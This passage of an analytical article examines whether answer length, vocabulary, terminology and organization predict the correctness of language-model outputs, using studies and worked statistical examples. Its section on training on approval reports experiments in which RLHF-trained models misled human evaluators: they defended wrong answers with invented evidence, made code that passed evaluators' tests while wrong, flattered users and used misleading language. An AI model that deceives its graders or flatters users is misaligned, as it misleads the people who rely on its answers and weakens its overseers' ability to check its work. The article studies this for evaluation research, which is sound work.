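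The figure comes from comparing the sum of the two traits, A, with their difference, D. Before selection, each has a variance of 2, and they are independent of each other. For a standard normal variable, keeping the top tenth leaves a variance of 1 + zλ − λ², where z = 1.28 is the cutoff and λ = 1.755 is the average of those kept. This comes to .17, so the variance of A falls to .34. The variance of D remains 2, because approval doesn't depend on D. Since the two traits still have equal variances, their correlation is

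(Var A − Var D) / (Var A + Var D) = (.34 − 2)/(.34 + 2) = −.71

The traits need not start out independent. In the last row of the table above, traits that correlate at .40 before the same selection correlate at −.43 among the survivors. Any starting correlation below .71 becomes negative. The effect is weaker when approval is less consistent. If half the variance in approval is noise, two independent traits correlate at only −.26 after selection.

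Selection also makes the answers more correct on average, by 1.24 standard deviations in the noiseless example with independent traits. A developer could therefore be right that selecting for approval produced better answers, even though a grader who compared the surviving answers by their polish would still tend to choose the worse ones.

The closest practical equivalent of this illustration is to have a model write ten answers and keep the one with the highest predicted approval. Developers more often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and adjust the language model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. Training can raise the ratings by making answers correct more often or by making them more convincing. Where it can't make them more correct, any gain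 has to come from making them more convincing.

### What training on approval has done in experiments

The experiment that drew attention to this problem used small models from 2023 and 2024, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and defend its choice, and another to write programs. Human evaluators judged outputs from before and after the training. They had three minutes for each question or ten for each program, and could run their own tests on the programs. The researchers checked the answers separately against an answer key. They checked the programs with unit tests, which run a program on set inputs and compare its output with the correct one.

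| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general ratings of chatbot answers | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of arguments for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points in the setup in the first row. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong.

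The model that answered questions learned to defend wrong choices with consistent arguments and invented evidence that evaluators found more convincing. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex logic, so evaluators relied more on their own quick tests. Wrong programs typically failed the first test before the model was trained, but afterwards they sometimes passed every test an evaluator wrote. Quick tests are content cues, so training on approval can undermine content cues as well as polish.

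Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that flaws in the setup caused much of this. The training code cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. They reran the first of the three setups with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and they no longer saw predicted approval rise while accuracy fell.

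This objection is serious, but Chandna and colleagues reran only one setup and did not repeat the human evaluations. The original result still shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming more correct, although that model had little chance of learning to be right and was trained with a reward that couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The rerun suggests that the same kind of training can make answers more accurate when both the model being trained and the reward model have the facts. When Chandna and colleagues restored the shortened stories but kept the newer model, it learned little but still did not become less accurate while gaining approval, so the effect seems to depend on details of the setup. They don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

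*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports related side effects. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80 percent of a model's responses, an increase of 48 percent. On a test set about marketplace products, the model also produced more of all four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). On a second set, about political topics, the increases were smaller, about 4 to 10 percent.

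Other research concerns sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human evaluators tended to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs, and that training on these preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes when a bias in the preference data carries over into the reward and then into the model's behavior.

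These results make it plausible that training on approval makes the cues graders like less reliable as signs of correctness. They don't establish that the cues reverse, which would mean that among a trained model's own answers, the more polished ones are less often correct. The experiments compare a model before and after training, and people can approve a larger share of its wrong answers after training without such a reversal.

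### Complex prose in AI-assisted manuscripts

The largest study to report a reversal concerns scientific papers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) draws on 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online, usually before peer review. The preprints came from three repositories that together cover the natural sciences, the social sciences, law and the humanities. The test of writing and merit used about 264,000 manuscripts written since 2023.

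To measure how complex the writing was, they reversed the sign of the Flesch Reading Ease score, a standard formula for how easy a text is to read:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

In this formula, adding a tenth of a syllable to the average word raises complexity by about as much as adding eight words to the average sentence. The measure is a surface cue, like a word count. The proxy for merit was whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024.

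To identify AI-assisted papers, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared the rewrites with the originals to find the model's typical word choices, and then looked for those choices in later abstracts. The papers they identified had more complex writing on average. Among the other papers, more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication, as one might expect if careful and knowledgeable authors write dense prose. Among AI-assisted papers, it was associated with a lower chance. This held in all three repositories and after controls for field and the month the preprint appeared.

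Kusumegi and colleagues found the same pattern for syllables per word, present participle clauses and promotional language. They also examined all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, using reviewers' scores instead of publication. More complex writing again went with higher scores for unassisted submissions and lower scores for assisted ones. This check is useful because it includes rejected papers and doesn't depend on how quickly a journal publishes.

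However, neither outcome is independent of the writing, because the peer reviewers who decide what a journal publishes also read the prose. If reviewers in 2023 and 2024 had begun to recognize and dislike machine-sounding text, the most machine-sounding papers would have done worse even if their science was just as good. The reversal would then partly reflect how reviewers reacted to the prose. The ICLR scores have the same weakness. Replication, or a count of errors in the papers, would be a better test of merit.

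### Other explanations for the reversal

Authors who use AI tools may differ from those who don't, for example by being less experienced or less confident in English. But a difference in average quality between the two groups would not produce a reversal, because the researchers looked at the relation between complexity and publication within each group. This explanation would work only if the AI users with the weakest papers also produced the most complex text.

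After authors began using AI, they posted 36.2 percent more papers than similar authors who did not use it in one repository, and over 50 percent more in the other two. Some of the additional papers may be ones they would once have abandoned. If authors also revised the AI's text least in those papers, the weakest papers would have the most complex writing. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that authors chose whether to use AI, and they don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

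The detection method also relies on abstracts, so it can miss an author who used AI only in the body of a paper and flag one who used it only to tidy the abstract. It almost certainly misses authors who edit the AI's text heavily. These careful users therefore tend to be counted as unassisted, which leaves the assisted group with a disproportionate number of authors who kept the machine's wording. The reversal may hold only for text that still reads like a model's output. Kusumegi and colleagues report supplementary checks on the detector and say that their results appear robust.

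Complexity may also be a proxy for how much of the paper a machine wrote. AI-assisted papers are more complex on average, so the most complex of them may be those with the largest share of machine text. Suppose that share correlates with complexity at .6 and with merit at −.3, and that complexity has no other connection to merit. Complexity and merit would then correlate at .6 × −.3, or −.18, solely because both are related to the share of machine text. A test would be to compare papers with similar estimated shares and see whether the more complex ones still did worse. The main text of the article doesn't report such a comparison.

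If complexity only tracks the share of machine text, it could still be a useful warning sign for a grading panel reading papers that people wrote with varying amounts of help from a model. It would not help the panel compare answers written entirely by a model, because the machine's share is the same in all of them.

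## Are longer machine answers more or less likely to be correct?

Better human forecasters on Good Judgment Open wrote longer justifications, whereas longer outputs from language models are usually more likely to be wrong. The evidence on models is more direct than the evidence on hiring or publication, because researchers can check a model's answer to a math problem against an answer key. But most studies measure the length of the working a model writes before it answers, not the length of the answer a grader reads, and many mix easy questions with hard ones.

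### Wrong outputs are longer on average

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before giving a final answer. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models of this kind on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Each model answered every question ten times. On MATH, wrong responses averaged 6,106 tokens for one model and 6,521 for the other, while right responses averaged 2,460 and 2,907. On GSM8K, one model's wrong responses were more than twice as long as its right ones, but the other's were only about a quarter longer.

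Truncation may explain part of the gap on MATH. The researchers stopped every response at about 8,000 tokens, and a response that reaches the limit before stating an answer counts as wrong, even if its working was good. With averages above 6,000 tokens, many of the wrong responses probably reached it. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, used a limit of about 32,000 tokens for most of their models. Responses close to the limit were almost always wrong, but even among responses that finished, longer ones were wrong more often, so truncation can't be the whole explanation.

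The pattern also appears in medicine. Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, tested the model DeepSeek R1 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Its reasoning averaged 8,118 characters when it chose the wrong option and 3,648 when it chose the right one (p = .032). But it got only seven questions wrong, so one or two very long pieces of reasoning could account for much of the difference. Moëll and colleagues propose 5,000 characters as a practical threshold for trusting an answer, but they derived it from the same 100 questions and did not test it on new ones.

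More recent work also finds that wrong reasoning tends to be longer. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong reasoning chain was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks. The lengths of right and wrong chains still overlapped substantially, so length was a poor basis for judging any single answer.

### Hard questions produce both long outputs and errors

Models tend to write more when a question is difficult, and they are also more likely to be wrong. Length can therefore predict errors even if writing more doesn't cause them. In the invented example below, a model answers an easy question 100 times and a hard question 100 times.

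| | Short answers correct | Long answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard question | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Both together | 80 of 100 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Across the whole set, longer answers are less likely to be correct (the correlation is −.31). Within each of the two questions, the correlation among repeated answers is zero, so a grader who already knows which question is hard learns nothing more about correctness from length.

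Models write more on harder questions. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sorted math questions into three equal groups by how often each model solved them. One model, Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B, averaged 5,700 tokens of reasoning on its easiest third and 16,600 on its hardest. Its reasoning averaged 12,400 tokens when it got the hardest questions right and 11,100 when it got the easiest wrong. Between those two groups, a reader who took shorter reasoning as a sign of correctness would trust the wrong answers.

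The comparisons by Hochlehnert and colleagues and by Moëll and colleagues do not separate length from difficulty. Nor do the strongest correlations that Su and colleagues report, −.68 and −.72 on MATH, which relate a question's average length to its average accuracy. (Averaging ten responses also removes much of the noise that a grader with a single response has to deal with.)

### Repeated answers to the same question

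When one model answers the same question twice, the question's difficulty can't explain a difference between the two answers. Hassid and colleagues generated 20 answers to each question with four models and discarded any that hit the length limit. They then compared the accuracy of the answers with the shortest reasoning to that of the answers with the longest. The questions came from three math competitions and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

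| Model | Math: shortest / random / longest | Science: shortest / random / longest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4 / 47.7 / 28.9 | 69.1 / 65.1 / 57.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0 / 55.5 / 37.8 | 64.7 / 62.5 / 57.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 / 68.9 / 56.7 | 64.7 / 63.7 / 54.5 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 83.3 / 78.2 / 58.9 | 75.8 / 76.2 / 63.1 |

So length does carry some information of its own, mostly among the longest answers. On the science questions, the longest of 20 answers was 5 to 13 points less accurate than a random one, while the shortest was at most 4 points more accurate and, for one model, slightly less accurate. Because these are the extremes of 20 attempts, two answers with a more ordinary difference in length would differ less in accuracy.

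Su and colleagues ranked each question's ten responses by length and calculated the accuracy at each rank. The shortest responses were most accurate in only one of the four combinations of model and question set. The second shortest did best in two, and the fourth shortest in the other. Accuracy fell among the longest responses in all four, though some of those will have reached the token limit.

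One likely reason is that long reasoning often contains failed attempts. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which tend to mark a change of approach. In math, wrong reasoning chains contained 1.5 to 3.7 times as many of these words as right ones. On science questions, *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer chains had lower stated confidence and lower accuracy. If length is a symptom of trouble, forcing a model to be brief would not necessarily make it more accurate.

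The evidence for this relation is less clear on the hardest questions. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) grouped responses to the same question by length and found that shorter ones were more often right on the hardest level of MATH. But on the hardest third of the science questions, Hassid and colleagues found that the reasoning behind right answers was as long as the reasoning behind wrong ones, or slightly longer. This is surprising because any remaining differences in difficulty within that third should have made the wrong answers longer.

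Guessing may explain it. A model that can't solve a four-option question will still be right a quarter of the time, and its lucky guesses should be about as long as its unlucky ones. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, estimates how common lucky guesses are. The model Gemma-3-12B got 38.6 percent of the same science questions right. If it knew 18.1 percent of the answers and guessed the rest, guessing supplied the other 20.5 points, or 53 percent of its correct answers. A guess is much more likely to be right when the choice is whether to stop or continue a statin than when the question needs a free-form math answer.

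### Reasoning length and answer length

A model can reason for many pages and then reply with one letter. Moëll and colleagues asked DeepSeek R1 to answer this way, so they measured only the length of its reasoning. In one case, the model settled on the correct option in its reasoning and then output a different letter. A grader reading output from someone else's model usually receives only the final answer, and some companies do not show users the full reasoning.

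Reasoning length can help such a grader only if it correlates with something visible in the final answer. Suppose it correlates at −.5 with correctness and at .3 with the length of the final answer, and nothing else connects correctness with answer length. The validity of answer length would then be −.5 × .3, or −.15. The .3 is invented, and the actual correlation could be close to zero for a model trained to give every answer in the same format.

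Models that answer without a separate reasoning stage provide closer evidence, since a grader would see all of their text. Althoubi tested eight model setups, four of them without such a stage, on problems with exact answers. The study measured AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen right response is shorter than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of .5 means that length doesn't help distinguish right responses from wrong ones. On 500 problems from MATH, the AUROC averaged .878 for setups without a reasoning stage and .872 for those with one. So the length of visible working can be a strong cue too, at least in math. However, these figures pool different questions, and Althoubi attributes the high values to harder problems drawing longer responses.

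Across all eight setups, the AUROC was .757 to .965 on open-ended math but only .521 to .798 on multiple-choice questions. Devic and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, concluded that length is informative because models are trained to reason, and reported that the effect remained after they adjusted for difficulty. Althoubi disputes the first point because length worked equally well for models without that training. Althoubi suggests that length looked weak in some earlier tests because multiple-choice responses barely vary in length, a problem known as restricted range.

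### Written answers of different lengths

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how length affects the accuracy of prose answers by asking GPT-4o for short biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects. It requested answers of different lengths, from 100 to 500 words, on the same subjects, which held difficulty constant. An automatic checker split each answer into individual facts and looked them up in Wikipedia and then, if necessary, with Google. The share of facts it could confirm fell from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 90.5 percent at 500 in the biographies, and from 98.1 to 96.9 percent in the descriptions.

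These declines are small, and the checker may have exaggerated them. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 89 percent of facts. True but obscure facts are harder to confirm, and they are probably more common in long answers.

Zhao and colleagues argue that accuracy falls in longer answers because the model uses its most reliable facts first and then turns to less reliable ones. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several. They also tested whether one mistake leads to others by making the first sentence of each biography false and letting the model continue. The model got 91.2 percent of the later facts right, compared with 90.8 percent after the original sentence.

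*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) seems to point the other way. Models did worse when asked for several facts in one query than when asked for the same facts one at a time, and right and wrong facts came in runs. Accuracy rose from 30 to 57 percent after four right facts in a row, and fell from 45 to 24 percent after three wrong ones. But difficulty could again explain the runs, since a model will get several facts in a row right about a subject it knows well even if no fact affects the next. Zhao and colleagues' altered sentence is therefore the better test of whether errors spread.

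These studies don't establish how length relates to correctness in a two-page expert answer from a current model. Biographies require recall rather than professional judgment, and Zhao and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Althoubi's models are newer but small, and they solved problems with short, checkable answers.

### When completeness is part of being correct

Some questions need a long answer. If a doctor asks a pharmacist which of a patient's six drugs interact, there are fifteen pairs to consider, and an answer that omits a dangerous pair is wrong even if everything in it is true. The same applies to a list of side effects to watch for or conditions a contract must meet. For these tasks, length should help until the answer covers everything essential.

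Every added claim is also another chance to be wrong. If each claim is true with probability .98, independently of the others, the probability that an answer with n claims contains no false ones is .98ⁿ, which is 82 percent for ten claims and 55 percent for thirty. The next table combines this with an invented probability that the answer covers every essential point. An answer counts as correct only if it covers them all and contains nothing false.

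| Claims in the answer | Complete | Nothing false | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | .40 | .90 | .36 |
| 15 | .90 | .74 | .66 |
| 40 | .98 | .45 | .44 |

Medium-length answers are the most likely to be correct. But in a set with equal numbers of short, medium, and long answers, the correlation between length and correctness is zero, so an analyst who fitted only a straight line would conclude that length doesn't matter.

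The result also depends on how the panel defines "correct". The longest answers do best if the panel ignores minor errors and passes any answer that covers the essential points, while the shortest do best if it looks only for false claims.

### What a grader can infer from length

When one model answers different questions, a long answer mostly suggests that its question was hard. Length can therefore help a grader decide which answers to check first. In the example with the easy and the hard question, checking only the longer half of the answers would catch 50 of the 70 errors. But a grader who has already accounted for a question's difficulty shouldn't lower the score again because the answer is long.

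When one model has answered the same question several times and the grader can see its reasoning, an unusually long chain of reasoning is a reason for suspicion. There is much less reason to prefer the shortest chain to one of average length. If the grader can see only the final answers, the longer one probably contains more errors in total because it makes more claims. That is a reason to check more of its claims, but length is weak evidence about whether the main recommendation is right.

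Length is least reliable as a guide to correctness when the answers come from different models. *U-Space* found that some models typically write more than others, so a long answer may only reflect which model wrote it. Models also respond differently to difficulty. On a task of matching maps to street photographs, *m2sv* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro reasoned for longer as the examples got harder, while two fine-tuned versions of a smaller model wrote about the same amount regardless. *SELFDOUBT* also describes reasoning length as an inconsistent sign of uncertainty across models.

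Even for a single model, a rule based on length may not carry over to new material. In Althoubi's data, the AUROC of length fell by .079 to .220 when the questions came from benchmarks other than MATH, and for most models it fell more than that of any other signal. Statistical corrections of scores for length may not carry over either. A pharmacist who wanted to use Moëll and colleagues' threshold of 5,000 characters would first have to check it on the model and kind of question they planned to use it for. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) found that length can also affect how well readers spot errors, but that is separate from whether length indicates correctness.

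## Do vocabulary, terminology and organization still say anything about correctness?

There is less evidence on vocabulary, terminology and organization than on length. A few studies of chatbots' medical answers compared the difficulty of the wording with expert ratings of accuracy and found a weak or inconsistent relation. How well terminology and organization indicate correctness depends largely on what the grader checks. A model can easily supply technical terms and headings but still misuse a term or make a recommendation that doesn't follow from its own explanation.

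### How models have changed vocabulary

Analysts usually measure vocabulary by how rare the words are in ordinary English, how long they are, and how often the writer repeats them. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) combines measures of this kind with others for sentence structure, cohesion and writing errors, 33 in all. Many medical studies use a single readability formula instead, such as the Flesch–Kincaid grade level:

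Grade level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A readability formula that combines word length and sentence length, such as the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, can hide a change in vocabulary. If the average word gains 0.05 syllables, the grade level rises by 0.59. If the average sentence also loses 1.5 words, the grade level falls by almost the same amount, so the text scores about the same as before.

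Language models tend to make vocabulary more complex and sentences simpler. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues analyzed 21.36 million scientific abstracts from 2020 to 2024. They found that in 2024 the words became longer and the text denser, while the sentences became shorter and simpler. To see whether models could be responsible, they asked ChatGPT to polish 1,000 abstracts that Chinese researchers had written in 2020. The polished versions had longer words and simpler sentences, and three other families of models produced the same pattern. Polishing made the vocabulary more sophisticated without changing the research behind the abstracts.

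This shows a shared shift in style, but not that all the texts became alike. Differences between Chinese and English-speaking authors largely persisted after polishing. If polishing shifted every text by the same amount, vocabulary would indicate correctness as well as it did before.

The style is probably more uniform when a model writes the whole text than when it edits existing text, a distinction made in the title of *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026). In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) traced much of the AI-like style to post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that continues text into a helpful assistant. They had models from before and after this stage continue the same human-written openings, from sources such as news articles and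 scientific abstracts, and kept only continuations of similar length. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 98.5 percent of the continuations from post-trained models but only 9.2 percent of those from the earlier versions.

Anand and colleagues also removed much of the style by subtracting a single pattern from a model's internal activity as it wrote. For 8 of 11 models, Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points, and the text still appeared relevant and coherent. This suggests that a model's style can be partly separated from what it is writing about. But a detector doesn't measure whether the facts stayed the same, and the models were fairly small, with openly available weights.

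### Difficult words and expert ratings of accuracy

*How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (Kara and Işık, 2026) provides the most direct test with recent models. Kara and Işık asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 30 questions that patients ask after spinal surgery. Three neurosurgeons rated the 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. Accuracy correlated at .02 with the Flesch–Kincaid grade level and at .03 with the Gunning Fog index, which counts words of three or more syllables.

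Several features of the study could have hidden a real relation. The surgeons gave the top accuracy score in 76.7 percent of their ratings, which left little variation to explain. They also often disagreed, so even the average of their three ratings had a reliability of only .50. With 90 answers, the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of .02 runs from about −.19 to .23. Dividing by √.50 to correct for the unreliable ratings widens it to roughly −.3 to .3. A validity as high as the .40 in the invented human example therefore looks unlikely for these answers, but a modest one is still possible.

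The prompt also asked for patient-friendly answers, which probably reduced the technical vocabulary. The readability software treated every line break as the end of a sentence, so an answer with many bullet points would seem easier to read even if its words were just as difficult. Kara and Işık had no answer key, so the accuracy ratings came from people who had read the same prose.

In another study, *Comparing the Accuracy of ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash*, Widhani, Maria and colleagues (2026) had five immunologists rate 66 Indonesian-language answers about lupus. Answers with easier wording scored slightly worse, but the correlation (.218) could easily be due to chance (p = .08), and the rating scale combined accuracy with clarity.

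Comparisons between models give mixed results. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury contained an inaccurate or misleading statement. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose answers were generally harder to read than those from ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity. But with only four models, there is a one in six chance that the two with errors would also be the two hardest to read, even if readability had nothing to do with accuracy.

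*Comparative Evaluation of Responses from ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4* (Taşyürek, Adıgüzel and Ortaç, 2025) assessed 100 answers about accidents during root canal treatment. Gemini's answers had the highest median score for reading ease, but their accuracy averaged 3.64 out of 5, compared with 4.56 for ChatGPT-5's.

Their figures also show why pooling answers from several models is risky. Differences between models accounted for about 51 percent of the variance in the Coleman–Liau index, which depends on word and sentence length, and about 13 percent of the variance in accuracy. These differences could produce a correlation of up to √(.51 × .13), or about .26, in either direction, even if the index had no relation to accuracy within any one model's answers. A grader who noticed this correlation would be learning which models tend to be accurate, and could learn that more directly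 by finding out which model wrote each answer.

Changing the instructions can also create a correlation between vocabulary and accuracy. In *ChatGPT and low back pain*, asking GPT-4 to write at a fourth-grade level made its answers easier to read but less accurate, possibly because simplifying them meant leaving out important details. In a panel that mixed those answers with ordinary ones, harder words would go with greater accuracy, but they might not in a panel whose answers all came from the same prompt.

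### Attempts to predict errors from style

A model's wording can indicate how confident it is without indicating whether its answer is correct. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning that nine models wrote out for 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They counted phrases of up to five words, adjusted the counts for length, and used them to predict both the model's confidence in its answer and whether the answer was correct. In one model's reasoning, the word "looking" had a standardized weight of 2.16 for confidence and 0.00 for correctness. "Option" and "answer" showed the same pattern.

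As with length, the difficulty of the question can mislead here. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that, in tests of 14 models, reasoning became less legible on harder questions. But when a model answered the same question many times, legibility had no real correlation with performance.

Rare words in a question seem to be a poor warning that a model will hallucinate, or make up information. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) examined 369,837 questions and found that rare words had little association with hallucination. Vague questions and those with deeply nested clauses carried more risk. A pharmacist therefore has little reason to distrust an answer just because the question contained many unusual drug names.

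*Confabulation* (2024) found that hallucinated replies in a set of dialogues were more like stories than versions that editors had corrected. Each extra unit on a scale of narrativity, or how much a text resembles a story, multiplied the odds of hallucination by about 1.9. However, removing errors can also make a reply less like a story, so the difference may partly reflect the editing. A better comparison would use unedited right and wrong answers.

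*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) looked for hallucinations, or made-up words, in speech recognition transcripts. Without a correct transcript for comparison, no single text feature predicted them well, and a simple classifier that combined such features caught only 15.5 percent of them. Expert answers are a different kind of text, but a grader without an answer key faces a similar problem.

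Tools that detect hallucinations from text alone often use information other than vocabulary, terminology and organization. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of these tools, sorts them into those that ask the model how confident it is and those that check whether several of its answers to the same question agree. Neither approach depends on how sophisticated or well formatted a single answer is.

### Using technical terms and using them correctly

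Suppose a model gives the pharmacist this invented answer about the patient who takes simvastatin and needs clarithromycin:

> **Mechanism.** Clarithromycin is a strong inhibitor of CYP3A4, the enzyme that metabolizes simvastatin.
>
> **Effect.** Inhibition increases simvastatin's clearance, so its plasma concentration rises and myopathy becomes more likely.
>
> **Recommendation.** Therefore, continue simvastatin, but take the two drugs twelve hours apart.

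To measure terminology as a surface cue, an analyst could count the terms in a text that appear in a pharmacology glossary and divide by the text's word count. This answer would score high, with seven different terms in 37 words, not counting the drugs' names. A formula based on syllables is a poor substitute because it would count "simvastatin" as difficult every time it appeared but not "clearance", which has only two syllables.

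The answer misuses the term "clearance", which means the volume of plasma from which the body removes a drug in a given time. Inhibiting the enzyme reduces clearance, which is why the concentration rises. A pharmacist should notice that the sentence contradicts itself, but a reader who knows only that "clearance" is a pharmacology term will see nothing wrong with it.

The recommendation to take the drugs several hours apart is a subtler mistake. This is standard advice when two drugs bind to each other in the gut, as calcium tablets do with some antibiotics, but it doesn't solve this problem because clarithromycin keeps inhibiting the enzyme between doses. The answer combines the explanation for one kind of interaction with the usual remedy for another. Each part would look normal in a textbook, so only someone who knows both kinds of interaction is likely to notice the mismatch.

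Dubourg and colleagues found that people who know a rare fact are more likely to know the common ones. The same inference is riskier with a model, because it has learned from specialist and elementary texts without having to master the basics first. A pharmacist who sees a model name the right enzyme can infer little about whether it will handle drug clearance correctly.

An expert could measure the content cue by sampling the technical terms in each answer and recording the share used correctly. None of the studies above did this and compared the result with an answer key, so they don't show how valid the cue is in machine text. It won't be perfect, since the ward could still have acted safely on the answer if it had confused clearance but told the patient to stop simvastatin.

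### Tidy headings and connected arguments

Visible organization is as easy to count as terminology. *Who's Your Judge?* (2025) gives suitable measures, including the number of lists and paragraphs and the frequency of connectives such as "however" and "moreover". Organization also varies by model. According to *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT tended to bold key points and add headings, while Claude tended to use simple lists. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer versions may differ.

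*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that models learned this formatting from their training data, which includes a lot of text from websites where headings and lists are standard. If so, a heading mainly reflects what well-regarded web text looks like. It may still help the pharmacist find the recommendation, but the model would probably have added the heading whether or not it had the drug interaction right.

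The available studies provide little evidence on whether better-organized answers are more often correct. *Evaluating large language models for myocardial infarction public health education* reports a mismatch between the apparent structure of answers about heart attacks and their safety. Of 75 answers from three models, 5 were incorrect and another 4 were potentially harmful, but these totals don't show whether errors were more or less common in the better-structured answers. Taşyürek and colleagues' accuracy ratings don't resolve this either, because an answer had to be "well-organized" to earn the top score. Any correlation between organization and accuracy would be partly built into the ratings.

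Logical structure is harder to measure because a grader has to follow the argument. One test is to reverse an earlier step and check whether the later steps would have to change. In the invented answer, the advice to take the drugs twelve hours apart does not depend on the explanation. "Therefore" makes the two look connected, but the advice would fit better if the explanation had been that the drugs bind to each other in the gut.

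Now suppose another answer is identical except that it says inhibition *reduces* clearance and ends with "Therefore, stop simvastatin until the patient has finished the clarithromycin."

| Feature | Kind of cue | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | Surface | 3 | 3 |
| Uses of "so" and "therefore" | Surface | 2 | 2 |
| Different technical terms | Surface | 7 | 7 |
| Technical terms used correctly | Content | 6 | 7 |
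| Later parts that follow from earlier ones | Content | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

A grader using only the three surface cues would give both answers the same score. If every pair in a set were like this one, those cues would have zero validity, while a grader using either content cue would identify the correct answer every time.

Real answers won't be so easy to tell apart, partly because a valid argument can start from a false premise. Suppose a third answer says that clarithromycin barely affects CYP3A4, so simvastatin levels will stay about the same and the patient can take both. Each step follows from the one before, and the same argument would be reasonable for azithromycin, a related antibiotic that has little effect on the enzyme, but it is dangerous for clarithromycin. The pharmacist would have to check the opening claim as well as the reasoning, in this case by looking up clarithromycin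 in a table of CYP3A4 inhibitors.

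## How heavily do graders rely on cues that have lost their validity?

In the worked example with three cues, the grader's achievement was .56, and almost two thirds of it came from length and terminology. Suppose the same grader, using the same weights, scores machine answers in which those two cues are unrelated to correctness but the checked claims are as informative as before. Achievement falls to .40 × .50, or .20. If the grader ignored the two cues but otherwise scored the same way, achievement would be .20/√.59, or .26, because dropping them removes .41 of the variance in the scores. Of the total fall of .36, then, .30 comes from the two cues losing their validity and .06 from the grader continuing to rely on them.

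Relying on outdated cues can also make a grader too lenient, which a correlation doesn't show. If nearly every machine answer is long and technical, a grader who gives credit for length and technical language will score nearly all of them higher, including the wrong ones. A panel deciding which answers to pass could then pass more wrong answers.

Both harms depend on how much weight graders give these cues. The best experiments on this tested lay readers. Studies of experts mostly record which answer the experts preferred, without independently checking which was right.

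### Longer explanations made readers more confident

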